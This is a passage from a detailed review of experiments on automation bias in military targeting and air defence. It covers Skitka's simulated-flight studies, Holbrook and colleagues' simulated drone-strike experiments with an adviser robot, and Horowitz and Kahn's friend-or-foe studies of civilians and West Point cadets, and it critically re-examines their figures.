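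Fear of blame may push operators in different directions depending on their position. People often judge a harmful action more harshly than a harmful failure to act. This attitude should encourage an officer in the loop to refuse, because the attack needs her approval. It should encourage an operator on the loop to stay silent, because the attack proceeds unless he stops it. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments, with 1,811 people in total, that complicate this account. Participants judged the driver of an ordinary car by whether he minimised the harm. They judged somebody monitoring a self-driving car by whether he took action, and began with a more favourable view of acting. An operator who fails to stop a machine's error may therefore get less sympathy than he expects. In air defence he can also be blamed for stopping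 a launch if the incoming missile turns out to be real.

Having a machine to blame doesn't guarantee that people will defer to it either. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets video with AI-style labels, some of which were wrong, and the labels made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions to shoot. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate, which could have encouraged them to rely on what they saw themselves.

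Moral buffering remains a plausible explanation of rubber-stamping. Working with a machine lowers the responsibility that people report, at least in some tasks, but nobody has shown that this makes them approve bad nominations they would otherwise have rejected. Some studies offer indirect support, because people made fewer automation errors when they had to justify their decisions. But having to justify a decision may improve checking without changing how responsible people feel. A direct test would give two groups of officers the same nominations and evidence, present the machine's output to one group as a decision and to the other as one more piece of information, and measure how responsible the officers felt before they answered. If buffering causes rubber-stamping, the first group should feel less responsible and approve more of the bad nominations, and the difference in feeling should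 account for the difference in approvals.

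## Laboratory studies of missed threats and wrongly followed advice

In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide in advance when an aid will fail, then count how often each participant misses an event because the aid gave no alert (an omission) or follows its wrong advice (a commission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) did this for both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. They compared students who flew a simulated flight with an automated aid to students who flew without one. Skitka describes the experiment more fully in her report to NASA.

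### A simulated flight with a faulty aid

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. On one part of the screen, the student used a joystick to keep her aircraft's symbol on a moving target, which took most of her attention. She also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If she missed a gauge, it went back to normal after ten seconds.

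Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Each student faced 100 events. The aid was silent for six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the map and gauges were always right.

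Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). The experimenters counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, but they did so for both groups, so this doesn't explain the gap. Commission errors were even more common, with aided students following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

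The students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, and 94 per cent of its instructions were correct, but the students estimated these figures at about 81 and 82 per cent. This fits the idea that people use automation to save effort better than the idea that they overtrust it.

Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This might be the diffusion of responsibility that people worry about in targeting, but the students could also have meant only that they left some of the monitoring to the aid. They also answered after the flights, when they already knew how much they had relied on it.

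Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that unaided students outperformed those with an automated aid. In the NASA report's figures, however, the aided students did better over all 100 events, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. On the 12 where it failed, they gave about six fewer, partly because the unaided students had no false instructions to resist.

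Whether the students were better off with the aid depends on how much harm each error does. They were better off with it if every error does the same harm, but worse off if an error on one of the aid's 12 failures does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event. The ratio could easily be higher than that for a targeting system, for example if errors on ordinary events let a militant escape and errors on the system's failures kill a family.

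Skitka ran another experiment to test whether a second person would catch what the first missed, but pairs did no better than individuals on either type of error. The 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, used the same kind of aid, with six failures of each type. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either, and the only training that reduced commission errors taught students about the two kinds of error by name.

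The result is discouraging for anyone who counts on several reviewers to catch a bad nomination. But the second student in each pair also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties. Targeting staff usually have other duties too, but Skitka did not test a second person whose only job was to check the aid.

### How a targeting omission happens

An out-of-date database can prevent an alert about civilians. If a family has moved into a warehouse still listed as unused, the display shows nothing there, and an officer may assume that the building is empty. In air defence, the software may fail to flag an incoming aircraft while the operator is busy with the tracks it did flag.

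A crowded display makes unflagged changes easier to miss. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, describe an experiment by Durlach in which people watched a military map for changes to its icons. They noticed 79 per cent of changes in an icon's position under ordinary conditions, but only 37 per cent when a distracting event, such as a window closing, happened at the same moment. On a real map, a change of position could mean that an enemy unit has moved or that a friendly unit is moving into the area of a planned strike.

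Automation can also reduce omissions. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants supervised a drone and a ground robot, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that moved. When software recognised the drone's targets for them, participants noticed more changes on the map and reported a lower workload. They did better still when the software was turned on only after they had begun to miss changes.

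This is the opposite of what happened in the flight task, probably because the two aids had different jobs. Skitka's students could wait for the aid to alert them to the events they were supposed to watch for. The target-recognition software did not monitor the map, so participants had no reason to wait for it to report a moving icon, and it freed some of their attention for looking. If this explanation is right, a tool that identifies vehicles might help an officer notice civilians, while a tool meant to detect civilians might make her look for them less.

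Researchers measure omissions much less often than commissions, mainly because omissions are harder to stage. An experimenter can test for a commission error by showing a wrong recommendation and recording the answer. Testing for an omission takes longer, because participants must work long enough to expect alerts before the experimenter withholds one, and they must be free to act without it. Many experiments instead present one target after another and ask whether to attack it, so participants never have to notice anything unprompted. Skitka's design produced only six observations per student from more than an hour of flying.

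An omission experiment also needs a group that works without the aid. If the unaided students had also missed 41 per cent of the events, the result would have shown only that the gauges were hard to watch.

Investigators of real strikes have a similar problem. They can use a log of nominations and approvals to find a wrong recommendation that somebody accepted, but the log has no entry for an alert that never appeared. They usually learn of an omission only if an obvious disaster leads someone to ask what the screen should have displayed.

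### Recommending a target or supplying information

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, too many for a person to compare by hand whenever a new target appeared. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much of the choice of which missile to redirect should be made by the computer.

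They used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Level 5 roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, and level 6 to a human on the loop.

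Sixty-four engineering students, who had passed a quiz after about 90 minutes of training, each chose a missile for a new target in two scenarios. A printed table of missiles, targets and times stood in for the computer. In one scenario, circles on the table ranked three possible choices, and for half of the students the top-ranked choice was wrong. Those students had intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account, such as a warning that another target might soon appear.

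The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. The ranking had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but students were less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. To reject the wrong ranking, students had to combine the table with a separate piece of intelligence, which may have been harder than the other version of the task even without a ranking. Cummings and Guerlain don't report the relevant comparison, between students with the wrong ranking and students who had the same intelligence but no ranking. They also used a statistical test meant for pairs of answers from the same person, although each student saw only one ranked scenario. They acknowledge that the results don't establish cause and effect.

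Still, they thought the risk was serious enough to change the design. In the next prototype, the computer would work out which missiles could reach the target but would not recommend one. This removes a recommendation that the operator might wrongly follow, but the risk of omission remains because the operator may never consider a missile that the computer wrongly rules out.

Sarter and Schroeder, whom Cummings and Guerlain cite, tested how pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft, with and without a decision aid. Cummings and Guerlain's own experiment lacks this comparison. Pilots with the aid did better than those without it when the advice was right, but worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, its display should describe the aircraft's condition rather than tell the pilot what to do.

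In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested the same distinction in a military task. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One version of the software organised the relevant information, and three others made recommendations in different forms. The software was right in either 60 or 80 per cent of trials.

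Reliable help of any kind made decisions faster. When the software was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. At 60 per cent, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of help. So a display that only informs can also mislead an operator, for example by showing a wrong distance. But a participant who has to work out the answer must look at the data, and may see that something doesn't fit.

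Informing and recommending are hard to separate in targeting. A list of names sorted by a suspicion score contains no explicit recommendation, but an officer who starts at the top is following the software's advice about whom to consider first. A label such as "hostile" on a radar track is formally information, but it comes close to a recommendation to fire when the rules allow a crew to fire at hostile tracks.

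### Identifying friend and foe

Studies of aids that help soldiers identify targets have found that people can distrust the aids as well as defer to them. In research published in 2002 and 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer.

In the 2002 experiments, which involved nearly 275 students, participants tended to rely on themselves. They rated the automated aid more favourably than a human one in questionnaires, but were more likely to ignore its help in practice. In the 2003 experiments, participants initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, participants trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

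These students behaved very differently from Skitka's, although both groups had an imperfect aid. One likely reason is that Dzindolet's students saw the aid's mistakes, whereas a gauge that Skitka's students neglected quietly returned to normal. Skitka's students also had to keep tracking a moving target, while Dzindolet's only had to study a picture. An officer who reviews nominations may have plenty of time to look, as Dzindolet's students did, but like Skitka's, she may never find out that the software was wrong.

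Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid that, like the radio query in air defence, correctly reports a friend when a transponder answers. If nothing answers, it reports "unknown". The target could then be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade with a broken transponder, so a soldier who treats "unknown" as "hostile" may commit fratricide.

Twenty-four participants performed a simulated version of this task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The half who were told how reliable it was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others did. Participants' reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in it, but not with how reliable they believed it to be. Soldiers may therefore need to know the aid's actual reliability, though a figure from a test range will mislead them if transponders fail more often in combat.

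*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* describes a live-fire experiment in which twelve soldiers decided whether to shoot at friendly or enemy targets. The reliability of the automatic identification aid had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, and using the aid did not noticeably slow them down. With twelve soldiers, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Still, the results suggest that a soldier with a rifle can use such an aid without losing much time, so delay alone is not a good reason to skip the check.

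### Consistently reliable aids

Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review identifies consistently high reliability as a condition that makes automation bias worse. The consistency of a system's reliability can matter separately from its average error rate. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers handle several flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engine. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant system noticed about a third of its failures, while those with the changing system noticed about four fifths.

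Seeing the system fail probably kept people checking, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts. A targeting system that has worked well for weeks may become much less accurate if people in the area start sharing phones or the enemy begins to imitate civilian air traffic. By then, its users may have largely stopped checking.

High reliability also makes the remaining failures hard to study. An experimenter would need about 10,000 cases to observe ten failures of an aid that errs once in a thousand cases. Most experiments therefore use aids that fail much more often. Skitka's aid failed in 12 of 100 events, and Rovira's failed in at least one trial in five. People probably catch a larger share of failures when failures are frequent, so the laboratory figures may understate the share that operators of a very reliable system would miss.

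### Newer reviews of the evidence

These experiments used earlier forms of automation. The aids gave scripted answers or followed simple rules, and one was a sheet of paper. Experimenters could show the contrary evidence on the same screen and tell participants that it was correct. Modern decision-support software may combine thousands of pieces of information into one score, and users may have no separate reading to check it against.

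Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, only six of them in health care, and considered how hard each task was to verify. Among people doing a single task, automation bias typically appeared when they had to diagnose something and checking the answer was complicated. Deciding whether a man's movements and contacts mark him as a militant is closer to that kind of work than to watching a gauge. The review also found that few studies had tested whether people with automation made significantly more errors than a control group, so estimates of automation bias may be less certain than the number of studies suggests.

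Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that excessive trust and limited attention are not enough to explain automation bias, which also depends on people's professional expertise, their understanding of AI, and how much work it takes to verify an answer. It is therefore risky to apply a percentage from one experiment to another group of users, such as by treating the 65 per cent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed as an estimate of how many bad nominations an intelligence officer would approve.

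A 2025 survey of studies on explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output, found that automation bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many older experiments gave unfamiliar tasks to inexperienced students, so they may overstate automation bias among trained staff. But Kahn and colleagues concluded from a case study that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

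Expertise probably helps a military officer more when she can check the software's output against what she knows from her own work. An air-defence operator who knows how passenger jets climb and turn has grounds to doubt a "missile" label, but an intelligence officer can't use her knowledge of a district and its armed groups to judge whether a set of phone records deserves a score of 80 or 40.

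## Experiments in which people reverse simulated kill decisions

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with simulated drone strikes in which people could check a robot's advice only against their own memory, whereas Skitka's students could check a wrong instruction against gauges on the same screen. When the robot's advice contradicted their judgment, participants changed their minds more often than not, although the advice was random.

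### The task

Participants each took charge of a simulated drone that flew to 12 destinations. At each destination, they saw eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a tick, which meant enemy fighters, and four had a tilde (~), which meant civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could look at it for as long as they liked. They had to remember which symbol it had carried.

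The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated her confidence from 0 to 100, then did both again after the robot gave its opinion. The robot commented on her second answer, for example by thanking her for changing her mind or by repeating its objection. She then fired a missile or withdrew. Nobody told her after any of the 12 flights whether she had been right.

The robot turned towards the pictures as if watching them, but it could not process images. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not that answer was correct.

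Before the flights, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They explained that enemies left alive would also kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot said that its software could process this kind of imagery but was fallible, and that the decisions were up to the participant. It gave no error rate. The researchers programmed it to agree with the participant in the single practice trial.

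### The first experiment

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates, nearly all of them young, took part for course credit. For 66 of them, the robot was a life-sized humanoid in the room, and for the other 69 it was an animated version projected at the same height.

Participants' first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time. When it disagreed, they switched 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8 per cent.

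Participants decided only once per flight whether to fire or withdraw, so no one ordered a strike and then called it off. Holbrook and colleagues counted that decision as reversed if it contradicted the participant's first identification, as when someone answered "ally" and later fired. Reversals occurred in 61.9 per cent of the trials in which the robot disagreed.

These percentages also roughly show how well participants chose when to switch. If their first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as in the rest, then out of every 100 disagreements they changed about 38 right answers to wrong ones and about 20 wrong answers to right ones, which is 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. Switching equally often but at random would have left them 46 per cent accurate, so they could still distinguish right first answers from wrong ones to some extent.

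Final accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent only in the trials where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 flights it was about 63 per cent, because accuracy barely changed when the robot agreed. A press statement, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), omits this distinction and describes a fall from about 70 per cent to about 50.

Participants' confidence in their first answers averaged 55 out of 100. It averaged 66 when they later resisted the robot and 49 when they later switched. Switching did not raise their confidence, which was still about 48 afterwards. They were ready to fire or withdraw despite being this unsure of their answers.

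Participants who kept their answer despite the robot's objection lost about 9 points of confidence, while those who kept it after the robot agreed gained 16. The gain was unjustified because the robot's agreement was random. In a targeting cell, an officer might report confidence in a nomination when much of that confidence came from the software she was supposed to be checking.

Participants who first answered "ally" changed their answer less often than those who first answered "enemy", and they were also less likely to reverse their decision about whether to kill. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They suggest that bad advice to attack may sway people less than bad advice to hold fire. This is mildly encouraging for strikes on people in houses, where the worst error is usually attacking the wrong person. In air defence, the same reluctance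 could make a crew too ready to trust software that classifies an incoming missile as harmless.

### A larger sample and plainer robots

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 423 people in the United States through an online platform. Their average age was 42, compared with 21 in the first experiment. The task was the same, but each participant interacted with one of three robots on their own screen. The first was the animated humanoid from the first experiment. The second was an inert machine with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third looked identical to the second and gave the same spoken introduction, but during the flights it only displayed its identification in a text box.

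The participants' first answers were right in 65.0 per cent of trials. They switched in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and in 66.7 per cent they made a decision about killing that contradicted their first identification. Their confidence changed much as the students' did, except that it rose slightly, from 50 to 54, when they switched.

Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 41.3 per cent when the robot disagreed. Participants switched their answers in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and if they had done so at random, they would have been right about 45 per cent of the time. The lower reported figure suggests that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the paper's statistical analysis indicates the opposite. These results are hard to reconcile unless first answers happened to be much more accurate in the disagreement trials than in the others. The switching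 rate is therefore safer to rely on than the accuracy figure.

### Appearance and perceived intelligence

The robot's physical form made little difference. In the first experiment, the robot in the room had no more influence than the projected one. In the second, participants switched in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the talking machine and 65.1 per cent with the text box. Conversation seems to have raised the rate by about three percentage points, with no further increase from a human shape.

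The results with the text box also help to rule out politeness as the main explanation. The talking robots thanked people who changed their minds to agree and complained to those who did not, which could have made disagreement awkward. But people changed their minds almost as often in response to the text box, which did neither.

Other studies have produced mixed findings on appearance. Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, found that a human-like form affected whether people would trust a robot with things like valuables, passwords and children. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that users may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. Holbrook and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that such findings can be reconciled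 if people judge a machine by whether it seems suited to the job. A face may suggest that a robot can look after a child, but it has no obvious bearing on recognising symbols in photographs. Most targeting software has no face, so the text box is the closest of the three to what an officer would use.

How intelligent the robot seemed mattered more. In both experiments, participants who rated it as more intelligent switched more often when it disagreed. In the second experiment, participants also rated how well they and the robot could each do this particular task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave the robot an average of 3.78 and themselves 2.85, and those who saw a wider gap in the robot's favour switched more.

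Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their answers at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not only because they wanted to conform. Participants' ratings of the robot support this, but they gave those ratings after the flights. People who had just followed the robot several times may have rated it highly to make sense of what they had done.

### Whether switching was a mistake

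By the disagreement formula, switching to random advice usually made decisions worse, but the participants did not know the advice was random. Anyone who believed the robot was more accurate than they were had good reason to switch, and on average the participants in the second experiment did believe this. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, the students who switched in 58 per cent of disagreements would have been relying on it too little.

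Whether this was overtrust depends on how reasonable the belief was. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the robot had said it was fallible. They also think one might have expected participants to become suspicious of an adviser that disagreed with them half the time.

The admission of fallibility gave participants little information about how often the robot erred, since software that errs once in a thousand cases is also fallible. People reasonably expect a computer to remember better than they do which of two symbols appeared on a picture. The participants had seen eight pictures in about five seconds, so a robot that described itself as programmed for this imagery must have seemed worth trusting.

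Participants could not infer much about the robot's accuracy from the number of disagreements either. If their errors were independent, a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a person who is right 72 per cent of the time in about 32 per cent of trials, or roughly four out of 12. It would disagree six or more times in about one in six runs of 12 trials. Participants also did not know how accurate they were. Someone who thought she was right only 55 per cent of the time would expect the same robot to disagree with her in 46 per cent of trials, which is close to the actual rate.

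The experiments are better evidence that people assume an untested machine is competent than that they trust machines irrationally. That assumption is still a serious problem for targeting. An officer may receive software whose accuracy nobody has measured in her district, along with a general warning that it can make mistakes. If she behaves like these participants, the warning will not stop her from deferring to the software when she is unsure.

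### How far the results apply to targeting

Participants could look at the target for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone and nothing in the photograph could settle the question. An officer reviewing a nomination may be able to replay a video, call an analyst or wait another day. The experiments can't show whether the officer would do so, so they don't test weak automation bias, in which people fail to check available evidence. They come closer to testing the strong form, in which people defer to the machine despite contrary evidence, though the contrary evidence that participants set aside was only an uncertain memory. The nearest military equivalent may be a soldier who glimpses a figure and then receives advice from software that conflicts with his own judgment.

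Holbrook and colleagues defend the experiments as a way to create a sense of grave stakes in a decision where the truth is unknown. They say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. In interviews and questionnaires afterwards, participants said they had taken the task seriously, and their reluctance to fire on people they had first identified as allies supports this.

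The researchers also tuned the difficulty so that participants would have some idea of the right answer but not be certain. The experiment required this, but the switching rate is therefore specific to a task of this difficulty. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that AI labels had no significant influence on decisions to shoot in fairly simple scenes, where people felt confident about what they saw.

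None of the participants took part as a trained weapons operator. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff, and several experiments with military samples have since found little deference or even distrust. Holbrook and colleagues also want to study the effect of real danger, which they suspect could make people trust a machine more, because their own task was demanding but not especially stressful.

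The switching rate also measures something that rarely happens in a targeting cell. Participants committed to an answer first, then met with disagreement in half of the trials. An officer who opens a nomination usually has no earlier answer to defend, which might make her more likely to accept a bad nomination. But she may also be able to check it by reading a file or asking a colleague.

The experiments also cannot show that people defer to machines in particular, because no participant received advice from a human. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that unsure people often change their minds when someone disagrees, but they find it striking how often participants did so when an error in the simulation meant the death of innocent people.

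They also respond to the suggestion that engineers should simply make the software more accurate, agreeing that this may work for narrow tasks in which AI clearly outperforms people. But software that learns from human judgements can pick up human biases, and developers can't measure its accuracy properly if an army presumes that the people it kills are combatants.

### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a direct replication. Holbrook's laboratory has moved on to studying emergencies in virtual reality. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe the design in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. A robot shows the participant around a virtual university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. When gunfire breaks out, the robot tells the participant to hide, and later tries to lead her past nearby exits towards a distant one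 close to the gunman. For comparison, some participants get a robot that switches itself off when the shooting starts.

Unlike in the drone task, participants in this design see the robot make mistakes before they have to rely on it, and they can see other people escaping through the nearby exits, which is evidence against its advice. In an interview for UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook said that people followed robots past clearly marked exits, and that in one study more than half delayed their escape because the robot told them to stay. He also said people followed humanoid robots significantly more than mechanical-looking ones, which was not the case in the drone task. An interview is weaker evidence than a published paper, and a frightened person following a guide is in a different position from an officer approving a strike. If the results hold up, though, they extend the finding to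 cases in which people could have seen for themselves that the advice was bad.

People have been harder to sway in other settings. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants matched images with keywords, heard from two robots and then gave a final answer. When both robots disagreed with them, participants took longer to answer but changed their minds in only about a quarter of cases. Two robots had much less influence here than one had in the drone task, so how often people switch clearly depends on more than whether a robot disagrees with them.

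Visible mistakes may partly explain such differences. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people hold conversations and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. People became more suspicious of the robot when it made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. Holbrook's drone participants never learned that the robot had been wrong. Repeating the drone task with the correct answer shown after each flight would show how quickly people stop deferring to a useless adviser.

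## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and civilians

Holbrook's participants were students and online volunteers, so their readiness to follow a robot may not predict well how military personnel behave. Experiments with cadets and serving personnel have mostly found less deference to machines, and sometimes a preference for human advice. But these experiments measured different things, and some of their best-known figures are easy to misread.

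### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

The largest experiment of this kind used civilians and later served as the baseline for a study of cadets. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They could tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The first five were easier; in the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

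After most answers, a teammate gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change her answer. The teammate was either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the researchers described the teammate either as extensively tested and trained for this task or as still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, regardless of the description. In one of the nine conditions, the participant received no advice and her first answer was final.

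Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in Holbrook's two experiments, because Holbrook counted only trials in which the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn counted every trial with advice. Advice that is right half the time at random will agree with about half of all first answers. If nobody abandoned an answer that the teammate had confirmed, participants changed their answer in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

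Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how this varied with what people knew about AI. They scored each participant from 0 to 1 on an index of knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to overrate it, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge of a subject makes people overconfident. The results broadly matched these expectations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent at the top.

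In the raw averages, switching peaked near the average score, which was only 0.22, so the people most inclined to switch knew about as little about AI as most other participants. The fall in switching at the highest scores is less certain. The published coefficients put the peak of the fitted curve at about 0.42, above the scores of at least three quarters of participants, and the curve falls to 16 per cent only at a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual scores, the curve is at about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

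These figures also combine switches to right advice with switches to wrong advice, so a higher rate isn't necessarily worse. In the appendix, Horowitz and Kahn separate the two for participants who had done badly in practice. Of the cases where following the AI either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, the share of corrections rose from about 50 per cent among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose when to follow its advice, although those who knew more may also have been better educated or looked more carefully at the pictures.

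The practice scores are a stronger reason to doubt that the switching was automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Most of them could barely do the task, even with feedback and unlimited time. If people can't tell the aircraft apart, a wrong recommendation doesn't contradict anything they recognise, so following it isn't automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition.

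### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap.

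Both rates probably understate how often people gave up a right answer. The statistical model used 870 trials. That is too many to be only the trials where people first disagreed with the AI, but about right for all the easier trials with wrong AI advice, after allowing for incomplete questionnaires. The model therefore seems to include people whose first answer was wrong, who had no right answer to give up. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier trials were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up about 11 per cent of their right answers and the civilians about 35 per cent. A similar estimate for Holbrook's students was 53 per cent.

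The cadets' advantage may thus be larger than the published figures suggest, but military training need not be the cause. The practice scores suggest that the cadets were simply better at telling friend from foe. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject the AI's answer that a guessing civilian lacks. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but five friend-or-foe questions are a poor measure of skill. If every civilian had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. Most of the variation among civilians was therefore noise, and adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of a real difference in ability.

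The cadets may also have tried harder. Their course director invited them by email and offered a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. Of those invited, 45 per cent completed the survey.

The two groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were far more widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. That exposure could well have made some people warier of advice from an "AI algorithm", for example if they had seen a chatbot invent a fact. It could equally have made others more trusting, so the direction of the error is unclear.

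The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets were all at one American academy, and the statistical model adjusts for age and sex but not for country. A new survey of American students of the same age would address the differences in both date and nationality.

Knowledge of AI doesn't appear to explain the cadets' results. They averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, but a person's score was not significantly related to following wrong advice in the model that controlled for group. This is evidence against crediting West Point's teaching about AI. Practice in making decisions under pressure could still have helped, as could the qualities that got the cadets into West Point.

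One result looks like calibrated reliance. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). Civilians showed no significant response to either factor. The cadets' response to the claim about testing was sensible, but it gained them nothing, because the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in this experiment. Officers in the field must also rely on such claims, and the software may not have been tested in conditions like theirs.

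The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often people switched overall. Its text gives 6.5 per cent for the cadets and 11.6 per cent for the civilians, but its tables give 14 and 23 per cent. The cadets switched much less often than the civilians in both sets of figures, but neither set can be safely compared with results from another experiment.

### How common algorithm aversion was

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. They classify 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials as rejections of correct advice and 3.9 per cent as cases of following incorrect advice. For civilians, the figures are 45.1 and 9.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

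These percentages are hard to reconcile with the study's design. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Each person had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice for civilians and 524 for cadets. The filter would have left only about half of these, but the percentages are shares of 1,592 civilian trials and 516 cadet trials.

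The advice was right in only about half of these trials, roughly 796 for the civilians and 258 for the cadets. Yet the paper counts 718 and 229 cases of aversion. If all of these were real rejections, first answers would have been wrong in about nine out of ten of the trials with correct advice, in both groups. People who guess are wrong only half the time. The count probably includes people who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer. This is an inference from the totals, and it conflicts with the paper's own description of the filter.

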